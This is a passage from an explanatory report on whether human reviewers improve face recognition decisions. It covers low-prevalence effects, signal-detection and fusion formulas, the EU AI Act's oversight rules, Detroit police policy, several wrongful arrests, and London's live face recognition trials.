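However, the reviewers recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs. Suppose an algorithm declares 10,000 matches, of which 10 are false, and reviewers check them all with the accuracy they showed in the higher band. They will catch about eight of the false matches but also reject about 3,300 of the 9,990 true ones. Total errors rise from 10 to about 3,300, and for every impostor the reviewers stop, they turn away more than 400 honest people. To break even, they would have to reject no more than about eight true matches.

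This example overstates the harm for two reasons. The researchers chose the lowest-scoring same-person pairs above the higher band, and an ordinary pair of photographs of one person would usually be easier to recognise. Reviewers also saw three times as many different-person pairs as same-person pairs, whereas almost everyone at a real gate is who they claim to be. This imbalance may have made reviewers readier to answer "different".

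The real rate of wrongful rejections could therefore be far below 33%, but it would have to be extremely low for review to reduce total errors. If reviewers rejected only one true match in 100, they would still turn away about 100 honest people to stop eight impostors.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for if it seldom appears. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Some of the first research on it concerned airport baggage screening, where staff examine a great many X-ray images that contain no weapon.

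In *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (2014), Papesh and Goldinger tested whether the same thing happens with faces. They showed people pairs of photographs taken an average of a year and a half apart. For some participants, half of the pairs showed different people, while for others only 10% did. Papesh reports in Scientific American that people missed 45% of the different-person pairs when these were rare. Later papers put the miss rate at 20% to 25% when half of the pairs showed different people.

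The researchers tried to reduce the effect in three experiments, but it persisted in all of them. In one, participants could correct an answer they had just given. In another, they had to state how certain they were of every decision. In the third, they could take a second look at some of the pairs.

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, argue that studies of face matching favour a shifted criterion as the explanation for why people miss rare mismatches. When nearly every pair matches, people become more willing to attribute a difference between two photographs to a new haircut or the passing of time. Correcting hasty answers would help if people instead missed mismatches because they stopped looking too soon. Some evidence does point to less careful looking, since people in the 2014 study answered faster when they wrongly accepted a mismatch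 than when they caught one.

Such a shift makes sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. In signal detection theory, the criterion that gives the highest percentage of correct answers is

c = ln(D / S) / d′

where D is the share of different-person pairs, S is the share of same-person pairs and ln is the natural logarithm. Take an officer with a d′ of 1.68, who would catch 80% of impostors if she had no leaning. If half of the people she checks are impostors, her best criterion is 0. If one in ten is an impostor, it falls to about −1.3. She will then be right almost 92% of the time, but she will accept about 68% of the impostors. If one in 400 is an impostor, as one estimate has it for passport applications, she will get the highest score by accepting more than 99% of them.

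An officer should behave differently if she considers an impostor worse than a delayed traveller. If admitting an impostor is k times as bad as stopping an honest person, the formula becomes

c = ln(k · D / S) / d′

If one person in ten is an impostor, a reviewer should lean toward neither answer when missing an impostor is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 400 is an impostor, missing one would have to be 399 times as bad. An employer who wants reviewers to stay strict when errors are rare therefore has to make clear that a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

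### Why do some studies find no effect?

Several studies, including one by Bindemann and colleagues (2010), have found no low-prevalence effect on accuracy in face matching. The photographs may partly explain this. In *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*, Davis, Dray and colleagues (2021) suggest that the effect may not appear with pictures taken on the same day, which leave people with few differences to explain away. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) found that the effect grew with the time between the photographs.

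Knowing how common mismatches are also seems to affect reviewers' accuracy. In the first of two experiments, Davis and colleagues tested 317 super-recognisers and 452 people of typical ability without telling them how common mismatches would be. Unexpectedly, the typical group was more accurate when one kind of pair was rare. In the second experiment, the researchers told 841 people at the upper end of the typical range what proportion of mismatches to expect, and the low-prevalence effect appeared. Real reviewers are more like the second group, since staff who check passports know that most travellers are honest.

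Feedback can also teach people that mismatches are rare. Kokje and colleagues point out that Papesh and Goldinger told participants whether their answers were right, whereas two of the studies that found no effect on accuracy did not. In *You shall not pass*, feedback made the effect worse. Giving reviewers more feedback may help them learn to compare faces, but it also reminds them that they almost never see an impostor.

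Kokje and colleagues tested the effect of rarer mismatches when an algorithm's answers were on the screen. Seventy-eight people judged three sets of 40 face pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different people. The frequency of mismatches made no significant difference to accuracy. However, people were clearly biased towards answering "match" in the 10% and 5% sets, and had little or no bias in the balanced set. The experiment could easily have missed a change in how many mismatches people caught, because the 10% set contained only four mismatches and the 5% set only two.

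The shift in criterion has therefore been more consistent than the fall in accuracy. Baker and Bindemann (2025), in *Decision-Making Framing in Facial Image Comparison*, found the shift again when they raised the share of same-person pairs from 50% to 80%. Changing the wording of the answers, for example by replacing "different" with "proceed to next trial", had no effect on people's decisions.

Experience does not seem to stop people from missing more fake identity cards when fakes are rare. Weatherford and colleagues compared people who checked identity cards professionally with people who did not. In their first experiment, participants judged 100 pairs, each a photograph of a person beside an American identity card, and 10%, 50% or 90% of the cards were fake. Both groups missed a larger share of the fakes when fakes were rare. The experiment included only 24 professionals, about eight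 for each percentage of fakes, which was too few to detect a modest advantage for them, but two further experiments also showed no sign of one.

Real impostors are much rarer than the mismatches in any of these tests. *You shall not pass* says that probably less than 1% of passengers have a fake ID and argues that laboratory studies therefore underestimate the problem. Weatherford and colleagues note that the effect has persisted through bursts of frequent mismatches, so adding cases with known wrong answers (seeded errors) may not keep reviewers alert.

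### Rare mismatches with a real algorithm

An algorithm can strengthen a reviewer's expectation that every pair will match, because the reviewer sees one "match" result after another. Mueller and colleagues tested this with 110 people in London. Only 16 of the 160 pairs showed different people, and the participants knew that about 10% would. They judged each pair first alone and then with help from a real algorithm. For 54 participants, that help was a similarity score from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5. The other 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch".

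Seeing scores improved sensitivity about as much as seeing only verdicts, but people who saw only verdicts leaned more towards "match", even in the answers they gave before they saw the algorithm's verdict on a pair. Their unaided criterion dropped quickly and stayed low, while the criterion of people who saw scores fell more gradually.

The scores also helped people judge when to be confident. Participants became much surer of their answers when the score was far from the threshold and changed their minds less when it was close. A verdict alone affected confidence similarly whether the score was clear or borderline, so people became too confident about borderline pairs.

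Mueller and colleagues recommend that users always see the score. It is easy to display, and their results suggest that it makes people less likely to accept mismatches. But the algorithm in their experiment made no errors, so they could not test whether scores help people catch false matches. In the experiment where Kokje and colleagues showed scores and verdicts together, the scores did not help people catch them. A false match between close look-alikes may also score well above the threshold, which would reassure the reviewer when she most needs to be suspicious.

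### Look-alikes and rarity together

Of these experiments, only Kokje and colleagues' tested people on an algorithm's false matches when mismatches were rare, and its 10% and 5% sets contained just one false match each. Edakoth and colleagues also used an algorithm's false matches, but three-quarters of their pairs showed different people. Papesh and Goldinger made mismatches rare but did not select them from an algorithm's errors.

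A rough calculation can combine the two. If rarity shifts the untrained reviewers' criterion as much as it seems to have in the 2014 study, and leaves their sensitivity unchanged, they would miss 40% to 47% of false matches in the higher band instead of 21%. They would also recognise about 84% to 88% of same-person pairs instead of 67%. Out of 10,000 declared matches with 10 false ones, they would catch five or six of the false matches and reject between 1,200 and 1,600 true ones.

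The true matches in this calculation are still unusually difficult, so the number of wrongful rejections is probably too high. The number of false matches caught may also be too high, because only one match in 1,000 is false here, compared with the one mismatch in ten that Papesh and Goldinger used, and because the reviewers in the calculation do not know that the algorithm has already declared a match.

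## When does a less accurate human still add something?

The reviewers in that calculation would do more harm than good if they could overturn the algorithm's matches, but they can still tell many same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Independent fusion uses that ability by averaging their ratings with the algorithm's scores, without giving them the final decision.

Averaging helps when the human and the algorithm make different errors. Suppose an officer and an algorithm both score pairs of faces from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). Harsh side light in a traveller's passport photograph lowers the algorithm's score to −0.5, but the officer notices the shape of his ear and gives the pair +2. The average is 0.75, which is correct. The next traveller has grown a beard. The officer gives −1 and the algorithm +2.5, so the average is again 0.75 and correct.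 If the beard had also pushed the algorithm's score below zero, the average would have been wrong.

### How good does the weaker judge have to be?

Let d₁ be the sensitivity (d′) of the better judge and d₂ that of the weaker one. If each judge's impressions are scored on a scale where random error has a standard deviation of 1, same-person pairs score higher than different-person pairs by an average of d₁ with the better judge and d₂ with the weaker one. Adding the two judges' scores gives an average gap of d₁ + d₂.

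The errors add up more slowly than the gap because some of them cancel. The variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The sensitivity of the combination is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the summed errors, and it is the same whether the computer adds the impressions or averages them.

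Combined d′ = (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + ρ))

The combination beats the better judge only if this is larger than d₁, which means that

d₂ / d₁ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Lowest useful d₂ / d₁ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Averaging an algorithm's judgments with those of a person who has half its sensitivity gives more accurate results than the algorithm alone if their errors are unrelated, but less accurate results if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

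In Carragher and Hancock's 2022 experiment with similarity scores, people alone had 0.41 times the sensitivity of the simulated system. That is almost exactly the break-even point, where averaging the person's and the system's judgments equally does as well as the system alone if their errors are unrelated. Such an average would have had a d′ of about 3.95, or 3.23 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Both figures are well above the 2.52 that people reached when they saw the system's answers and made the final decision themselves.

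Equal averaging gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one. If the errors are unrelated, the ideal rule multiplies each impression by that judge's d′ before adding them, which achieves the upper limit described earlier, √(d₁² + d₂²). This is never smaller than d₁, so adding a weaker judge with this rule cannot lower accuracy. An officer who is only guessing has a d′ of 0 and gets no weight.

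The more the two judges' errors are correlated, the less weight the weaker judge's rating should get, and the ideal weight reaches zero when the correlation, ρ, equals d₂ / d₁. If ρ is higher than that, the best formula gives her rating a negative weight to cancel errors she shares with the algorithm, though an agency would probably leave her out instead.

### Two people with unequal eyesight

The equal-weight formula for unrelated errors comes from *Optimally interacting minds*. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) used it to predict how well two people would do after talking to each other. Participants worked in pairs. They watched two brief displays of striped patches, and each person decided which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If the two disagreed, they discussed it and settled on a joint answer.

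In the first experiment, the partners in each of the 15 pairs had similar ability, and their joint answers were significantly better than those of the more sensitive partner. In the second, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. Pairs with unequal displays gained no reliable benefit. When the weaker partner had less than about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the stronger partner alone, as the formula predicts.

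The pairs of participants fell short of √(d₁² + d₂²) when one person's display was noisier than the other's. Bahrami and colleagues suggest that people can tell each other how confident they are but not how reliable that confidence is. A participant with a noisy display may still feel fairly sure, and the partner does not know to discount that confidence. Fusion by computer can avoid this problem, because an organisation can measure each person's accuracy on test pairs of faces and set the weights beforehand.

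### Averaging people with an algorithm

Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, looked for the same limit when one of the judges is an algorithm. They used existing ratings from 73 people: 27 forensic facial examiners, 32 students and 14 untrained people attending a meeting on facial identification. Each person had viewed 84 pairs of faces, for 30 seconds per pair, and rated each pair on a five-point scale. The researchers rescaled a neural network's similarity scores to the same range and averaged them with each person's ratings.

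Averaging a person's judgments with the algorithm's helped less the more the two differed in accuracy, with a correlation of −0.90 between the benefit and the difference. The same pattern held, less strongly, across all 2,628 possible pairs of people. The researchers' "proximal accuracy rule" is to combine two judges only when they are about equally accurate.

The algorithm had an AUC of 0.947. For people with an AUC of at least 0.855, which is 0.092 lower, averaging their judgements with the algorithm's generally improved the result. Most people with lower AUCs made it worse. The researchers therefore tried a selective system, which averaged the algorithm's judgements with those of people who met this threshold and used the algorithm alone in place of everyone else. They repeated the analysis with the 184 people and 20 difficult pairs from the 2018 comparison of examiners, super-recognisers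 and students, using the best algorithm from that study. The table shows mean AUCs.

| | First test | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Algorithm averaged with everyone | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Algorithm averaged only with people inside the gap | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| Two people paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Two people paired to give the best results | 0.973 | 0.961 |
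| Largest useful gap | 0.092 | 0.188 |

In the first test, averaging the algorithm's judgments with each person's raised mean accuracy, but 18 of the 73 pairings (24.66%) did worse than the algorithm alone, and the worst fell to 0.874. In the replication, which included more people with low scores, averaging did more harm than good overall. An agency that adds every available reviewer to a good algorithm may therefore lose accuracy, even if no reviewer can overrule the algorithm.

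The gains from selection are probably smaller than the table suggests. Phillips and colleagues chose the gap that gave the best average result, then measured the gain on the same people and faces. They also used the same answers to calculate each person's accuracy and the accuracy of the average. Someone who scored well by luck would therefore seem close to the algorithm in accuracy and would also improve the combined result. An agency would have to choose people based on one test and then have them judge new faces, where some of that luck would disappear.

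The replication also had only 20 pairs, 12 of one kind and 8 of the other. AUC compares every same-person pair with every different-person pair, so there were 96 comparisons. The algorithm ordered 92 of these correctly, and the selective system's median result was equivalent to 93.

The useful gap was twice as large in the replication, so an agency cannot apply the figure of 0.092 elsewhere. In d′, the measure the formula uses, the weakest useful person had about 65% of the algorithm's sensitivity in the first test and 43% in the second. Equal averaging would produce these break-even points if the errors had a correlation of about 0.37 in the first test and 0.02 in the second. These correlations are rough estimates because the researchers matched the algorithm's scores to the ratings by range, not by size of error.

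Both algorithms are old, with the one in the first test dating from 2015 and the one in the replication from 2017. As algorithms improve, fewer people will be close enough to them in accuracy to add anything. If an algorithm had an AUC of 0.999 and the same ratios held, a person would need an AUC of between 0.91 and 0.98 on the same faces to add anything. In the 2018 comparison, the median AUC was 0.93 for facial examiners and 0.68 for students.

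These tests also don't show whether adding a five-point human rating would help or hurt at the strict thresholds that border systems use. AUC averages over all thresholds, and 42 different-person pairs are too few to measure performance at a false match rate of one in a million.

### Do people and algorithms err on the same faces?

The value of a weaker judge depends heavily on ρ. Estévez-Almenzara, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, examined how far human and machine errors overlap. They ran two openly available neural networks on 5,460 pairs of faces. At least one network misjudged 363 of the pairs (126 false matches and 237 false non-matches). They showed people these pairs and 180 that both networks had judged correctly. For each pair, they averaged the answers of one White, one Black and one Asian participant,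 none of whom saw the networks' answers.

The groups of three wrongly accepted only 6 of the 126 false matches, or 4.8%. They also correctly rejected every different-person pair in the sample that both networks had rejected. But the groups wrongly rejected about 30% of the same-person pairs, and these errors were concentrated on the pairs that the networks had missed, especially those that both had missed. People could therefore correct these networks' false matches much better than their false non-matches.

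The difference may partly come from how people recognise sex and ethnicity. Participants were more certain that a false match showed two different people when the faces seemed to differ in sex or ethnicity. A good algorithm rarely confuses such different faces, so people would have less of an advantage over it.

Estévez-Almenzara and colleagues also estimated how much people could add if they judged only the most doubtful pairs. The two networks together were right on 93.5% of pairs. If people first judged the pairs on which the networks disagreed, then those with scores closest to the threshold, reviewing 10% of the pairs would raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points. This review would correct 148 errors, 98 of them false matches. The same amount of review without these priorities would correct 27.

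These figures are more favourable than a border agency could expect. Both networks learned from a collection of photographs that Microsoft released in 2016, and their 126 false matches in 5,460 comparisons is a very high rate by current standards. Each human answer also came from three people, whereas the individual volunteers whom Edakoth and colleagues tested on commercial algorithms' false matches missed between 8.5% and 21% of them. ρ probably rises as the remaining false matches become harder for people too, and a person then has to be closer to the algorithm's accuracy to be worth including.

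### Pairs and crowds of people

An organisation can also combine several people, either to replace a single weak reviewer or to produce a better human rating for fusion. The simplest way is to let two people talk. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, had 36 students judge faces alone, then in pairs, then alone again. On pictures from the Glasgow test, the pairs were right 93.9% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 90.6% their better members had scored alone. With harder photographs and another 36 students, the pairs scored 86.7%, significantly more than their better members' 80.6%. The better member's score is a demanding benchmark, because a student who outscores a partner on a short test has often been a little lucky.

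Having someone else in the room does not explain the improvement. In another experiment, students who gave their answers aloud to a researcher did no better than students who worked alone.

Ritchie, Flack and colleagues (2022), in *The pairs training effect in unfamiliar face matching*, found a similar gain among 40 people who came with a friend. Participants averaged 73.4% alone and 84.0% in pairs. The weaker partners also kept some of the benefit. Among those who returned for a final test, scores rose from 65.4% before the paired session to 77.3% just after it, and were still 73.8% about three weeks later. It is unclear what they learned. Weaker and stronger partners did not differ in confidence, and neither the content of their conversations nor their response times explained the improvement.

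Two people's judgements can be usefully combined without the people meeting. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, reproduced the advantage of pairs on a perceptual task by taking the more confident of two people's answers. The method failed on questions that most people got wrong, because people were more confident in answers that others shared, and so the more confident person was usually mistaken. Look-alikes that fool most reviewers could cause the same problem.

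Averaging ratings also works with candidate lists. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which students did a version of the Australian passport task, with four candidates for each applicant's photograph. Students working alone had a mean AUC of 0.873, while the averaged ratings of any three students reached 0.941. Groups of three who had scored well on earlier face tests reached 0.963. By this measure, averaging the ratings of three ordinary people helped more than selecting better individuals, and the two methods worked well together.

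The gains levelled off at about eight people. For n equally good judges who each have sensitivity d and whose errors all have correlation ρ, the formula for two judges becomes

Combined d′ = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The group's sensitivity cannot exceed d / √ρ, however many people join, because extra reviewers cannot remove the errors they all share. The improvement Balsdon and colleagues found with three students corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3. At that value, three people have 1.37 times the sensitivity of one, eight have 1.61 times, and an unlimited number would have only 1.83 times.

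In theory, people who compare faces in different ways should make the best teams because their errors would be less alike. Some teams in this study did consistently perform better than their members' scores predicted, but the effect disappeared when the researchers measured d′ instead of percentage correct. They concluded that good teams probably combined people who readily answered "match" with people who were reluctant to, so that these tendencies offset each other.

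Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, tested whether combining one person's repeated judgments improves accuracy, as combining different people's judgments can. In their first experiment, 113 people judged the same 80 pairs three times in one session. They averaged about 81% each time, but did not always make the same mistakes. Averaging one person's three ratings raised accuracy to 84.0%, while averaging ratings from three different people raised it to 88.5%. Waiting a week between attempts made little difference. Adding a colleague's judgment therefore improves accuracy more than having the same officer look again.

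Combining people's judgments helped most on pairs that about 70% of people judged correctly on their own. Easy pairs left little room for improvement, and when individuals were close to chance on a pair, so were crowds. This limits how much crowds can help with the closest look-alikes that a good algorithm returns.

### Why the gains disappear when the human has the last word

These methods depend on combining degrees of certainty. Carragher and Hancock point out that two people who answer only "same" or "different" cannot gain anything from each other on average. If they agree, their answer stays the same, and if they disagree, they can't tell who is right. An officer who sees only that a gate has declared a match is in a similar position. She knows how sure she is, but not whether the algorithm's score was far above the threshold or barely over it.

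Bahrami and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in another experiment. When two partners disagreed, a computer randomly picked one of them to make the final decision, and that person knew only what the other had chosen. Both then learned the right answer, so they could find out who was more reliable. The final decisions were still no better than those of the more sensitive partner.

Even a perfectly rational officer could add very little in this position. Suppose half of the pairs show the same person, her d′ is 1.63, and the system is right 97.6% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers. When the system declares a match, the odds that it is right are about 40 to 1. She should overturn it only if her own comparison of the faces favours a mismatch by more than 40 to 1. That would happen with about 7% of different-person pairs and 0.1% of same-person pairs. Her review would raise accuracy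 from 97.6% to 97.7%. Combining her rating with the system's full score, using ideal weights, would raise accuracy to 98.4% and remove about a third of the system's errors.

If she saw the score, she would have the information she needs, but she would also have to weigh it correctly. With these figures, the system's evidence should count about 2.4 times as much as her own. In the 2022 experiment, the volunteers who saw the scores of a system this accurate still did much worse than the system alone.

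Seeing the algorithm's answer first also makes the reviewer's judgement less independent. If a "match" label makes her more willing to accept a pair, she becomes more likely to repeat the algorithm's false matches, which raises ρ. To keep the gains from fusion, an agency has to record her rating before she sees the algorithm's answer and then decide by a fixed rule, which means she can no longer stop a traveller on her own judgement.

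## What do laws and police rules expect of reviewers, and what happens in practice?

A rule that takes the final decision away from the officer may produce fewer errors, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. High-risk systems include face recognition that identifies people without their active involvement, such as a street camera that compares passers-by with a list of wanted people.

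### The EU AI Act

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also requires suppliers to enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and stop it. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Awareness is a modest requirement. In the experiment with masked faces, volunteers who had read that the algorithm made errors still accepted about 30% of its false matches. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy for reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) suggests that compliance tests could range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A supplier might pass a checklist because its software has an override button and its manual has a page on automation bias, but it would take an experiment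 to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

For remote identification, the Act also requires at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The passport gate falls outside this rule because it only checks that travellers are who they claim to be. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider two checks disproportionate. These authorities are among the main users of such systems, so the exception could cover many of the uses the rule was written for.

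Even where the rule applies, the second check may add little. Suppose two people each miss 21% of close look-alikes, as untrained volunteers did. Both would miss about 4% if their errors were unrelated, but both could miss the full 21% if they made mistakes on the same faces. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two checkers to be the person operating the system.

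These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group of systems that includes remote biometric identification.

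### Police rules in the United States and Britain

Many American police forces treat a match as an investigative lead, not as proof of identity. Detroit has some of the strictest rules, which it agreed to enforce when it settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. The rules are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

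Detroit's police may run a face recognition search only with a still image, and only when investigating a serious violent crime or a home invasion. An examiner who finds a possible match needs the agreement of a second examiner and a supervisor. The report must warn that the result is not a positive identification, and that any match will be false if the culprit's photograph is not in the database. Before making an arrest, the investigator needs reliable evidence from another source and written approval from two commanding officers. A match is not enough for an arrest, even if a witness also picks the same person out of a line-up.

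The requirement for other evidence is probably more useful than the three sign-offs, because the people signing off may all have looked only at the same two pictures. Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that they had introduced three independent sign-offs after officers wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020. In February 2023 they still arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists notes that surveillance footage showed the culprit was not pregnant.

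Indiana has put a similar requirement for further evidence into state law, according to Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. Elsewhere, courts are starting to impose one. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio alleges in his complaint that the Florence police already had a policy of treating matches only as leads.

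British police attract attention mainly for live face recognition, in which cameras compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist. When the software finds a match, an officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. No act of Parliament specifically authorises the practice. Ojo reports in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* that the government's consultation on a legal framework ran until February 2026, and that a court decision two months later disappointed campaigners who had hoped to restrict the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology in London. By then the force had installed permanent cameras in Croydon, in south London.

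### Three wrongful arrests

The case behind Detroit's rules began in 2018, when a man stole several watches from a shop. Police sent a dark, blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned hundreds of possible matches. A trained examiner chose an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, who was not the thief. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her later testimony about the resemblance: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". She was describing the face feature by feature, which is how courses teach people to compare faces.

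Detroit detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, they showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the shop on the day of the theft. She had seen the thief only in the same poor footage. Her choice of Williams was therefore a second attempt to match unfamiliar faces using the same picture, rather than an identification from a witness's memory.

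The magistrate who approved the warrant was the last person who could have stopped the arrest of Williams, who spent thirty hours in a cell. According to the ACLU's *The Computer Got it Wrong*, the police did not include the still in their request or mention its quality. They also did not disclose that the contractor had never seen the thief in person, or that the matching photograph came from an expired licence although the state had a more recent picture of Williams.

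The picture in Christopher Gatlin's case was even worse. Two men had beaten a security guard at a railway station near St Louis, and the only image of one attacker's face showed him in a hood and a surgical mask. The Post reports that a detective ran it against more than 250,000 mugshots. The software returned several candidates, and the detective built a case against Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene. Local policy called such results "nonscientific" and warned officers not to rely on them alone.

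Eight months after the attack, officers showed the guard six photographs. He had suffered a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man and put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile. He then said he was unsure, and after a detective encouraged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap, the guard picked Gatlin. This was the only evidence in the police complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge eventually watched the video of the line-up and threw out the identification. The lead detective testified to not considering the whole procedure a reliable way to identify a suspect.

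In the third case, the image came from a building in Manhattan where a delivery man had exposed himself to a cleaner in February 2025. She described him as about 5 feet 6 inches tall and 160 pounds. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), a letter from the public defenders who represented the man police arrested, says that the New York Police Department's face recognition section searched for a match to the image and found none. A few hours later, a unit in the intelligence division matched it to Trevis Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed 230 pounds.

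It is unclear whether the second unit searched different photographs, altered the image or judged the candidates differently. The first unit had found nobody, and the investigation went ahead on the second unit's answer. An agency that keeps asking until someone finds a match will get more matches, including more false ones.

The New York Times' *How the N.Y.P.D.'s Facial Recognition Tool Landed the Wrong Man* (2025) describes what happened next. The examiner warned in the report that the match was "not probable cause to arrest". Detectives put Williams's photograph among those of five other Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair, and the cleaner picked him. Williams told the detectives he had been working in Connecticut at the time and asked them to check his employment records. The culprit apparently worked for Amazon, but the detectives didn't ask the company who had been delivering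 to the building. Williams spent more than two days in jail. His lawyers found that his phone had been about 12 miles away during the crime, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

### Why the line-up repeats the error

A line-up is a good test when police suspect a man for some reason other than his looks, such as a fingerprint or a tip. If he is innocent, he should resemble the culprit no more than the other men do, and a witness has little reason to choose him. Face recognition removes this protection because it selects him for looking like the culprit, so a witness with an excellent memory may be the most likely to pick him.

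Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose 60% of witnesses pick the culprit when he is in the line-up. When he isn't, 30% pick somebody, and they spread their choices evenly over the six photographs, so an innocent suspect has a 5% chance of being chosen. A witness is then 12 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If detectives thought their suspect had a 20% chance of being guilty, a witness picking him should raise that to 75%.

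Now suppose the suspect is a look-alike found by an algorithm. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post of such look-alikes, "Of course they're going to pick him." If 40% of witnesses would pick him even if he is innocent, a guilty suspect is only 1.5 times as likely to be chosen, and a pick raises the same one-in-five chance of guilt to just 27%. In both cases, the detectives see a witness who says she is confident.

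Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that involved line-ups of this kind. Detroit now requires a supervisor to confirm that there is independent evidence against a suspect before officers hold a line-up. It also requires an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is to show the photographs one at a time. The second rule would have helped Gatlin, because a detective steered the witness towards him, but it would not fix the main problem, which is that an officer who gives no hints can still show the witness a look-alike.

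Other checks can fail because the people making them do not know where a name came from. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to a mailing list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with the name Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software, but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized". Detectives compared the pictures and thought they looked alike. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

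### How many wrongful arrests have there been?

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false match. Their list does not include Osorio or a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville whose case Payne (2026) reported in September in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Adding these two gives at least 16 known cases.

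Other counts differ, partly because they use different definitions. The Post counted eight cases in January 2025, including that of Jason Vernau, whom the ACLU's list leaves out. The software had correctly identified him in a bank video, but he was there to cash a genuine cheque on the day of a fraud, and an investigator had sent police the wrong clip. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine cases in March 2026, and the ACLU's count reached 14 a month later.

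Nobody can turn these counts into an error rate. Most US police forces do not have to report that they use face recognition, and the Post found that only seven states had a law explicitly requiring disclosure. New York's police run thousands of searches a year but do not record how many succeed or fail. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7% of the defendants learned that the technology had played a part. People who do not know about a false match cannot report it, and those who plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence may never be counted.

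These cases also can't show how often reviewers catch false matches, because they include only the ones reviewers missed. When an examiner correctly rejects everyone on a candidate list, no arrest follows and journalists don't hear about it.

There is better evidence on whether police follow their own rules. The Post obtained detailed records from 23 departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests broke the department's own policy. The 23 departments may not be typical, because they had kept and released good records, which careless departments seem less likely to do. Some police forces defended such arrests by saying that officers can tell whether two photographs show the same person, but tests of passport officers suggest that officers often can't.

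### What London's trials measured

The most useful field data on reviewers come from the London Metropolitan Police's trials of live face recognition. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials and published an independent review in 2019. They analysed 42 matches. Officers judged 16 not credible and tried to stop the people flagged in the other 26, but lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 people showed that eight matches were correct and 14 were wrong.

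Nobody checked the identities of the people whom officers had dismissed, so the share of false matches that officers caught is unknown. It was at most 53%, or 16 of 30 known false matches, which assumes that all 16 dismissed matches were false. Volunteers did better in the laboratory, catching 79% of the hardest false matches. However, the officers had to decide quickly, and they could be less strict because a mistaken stop does much less harm than a mistaken arrest. They could also ask the person for identification, which established identity far better than looking longer at the pictures would have.

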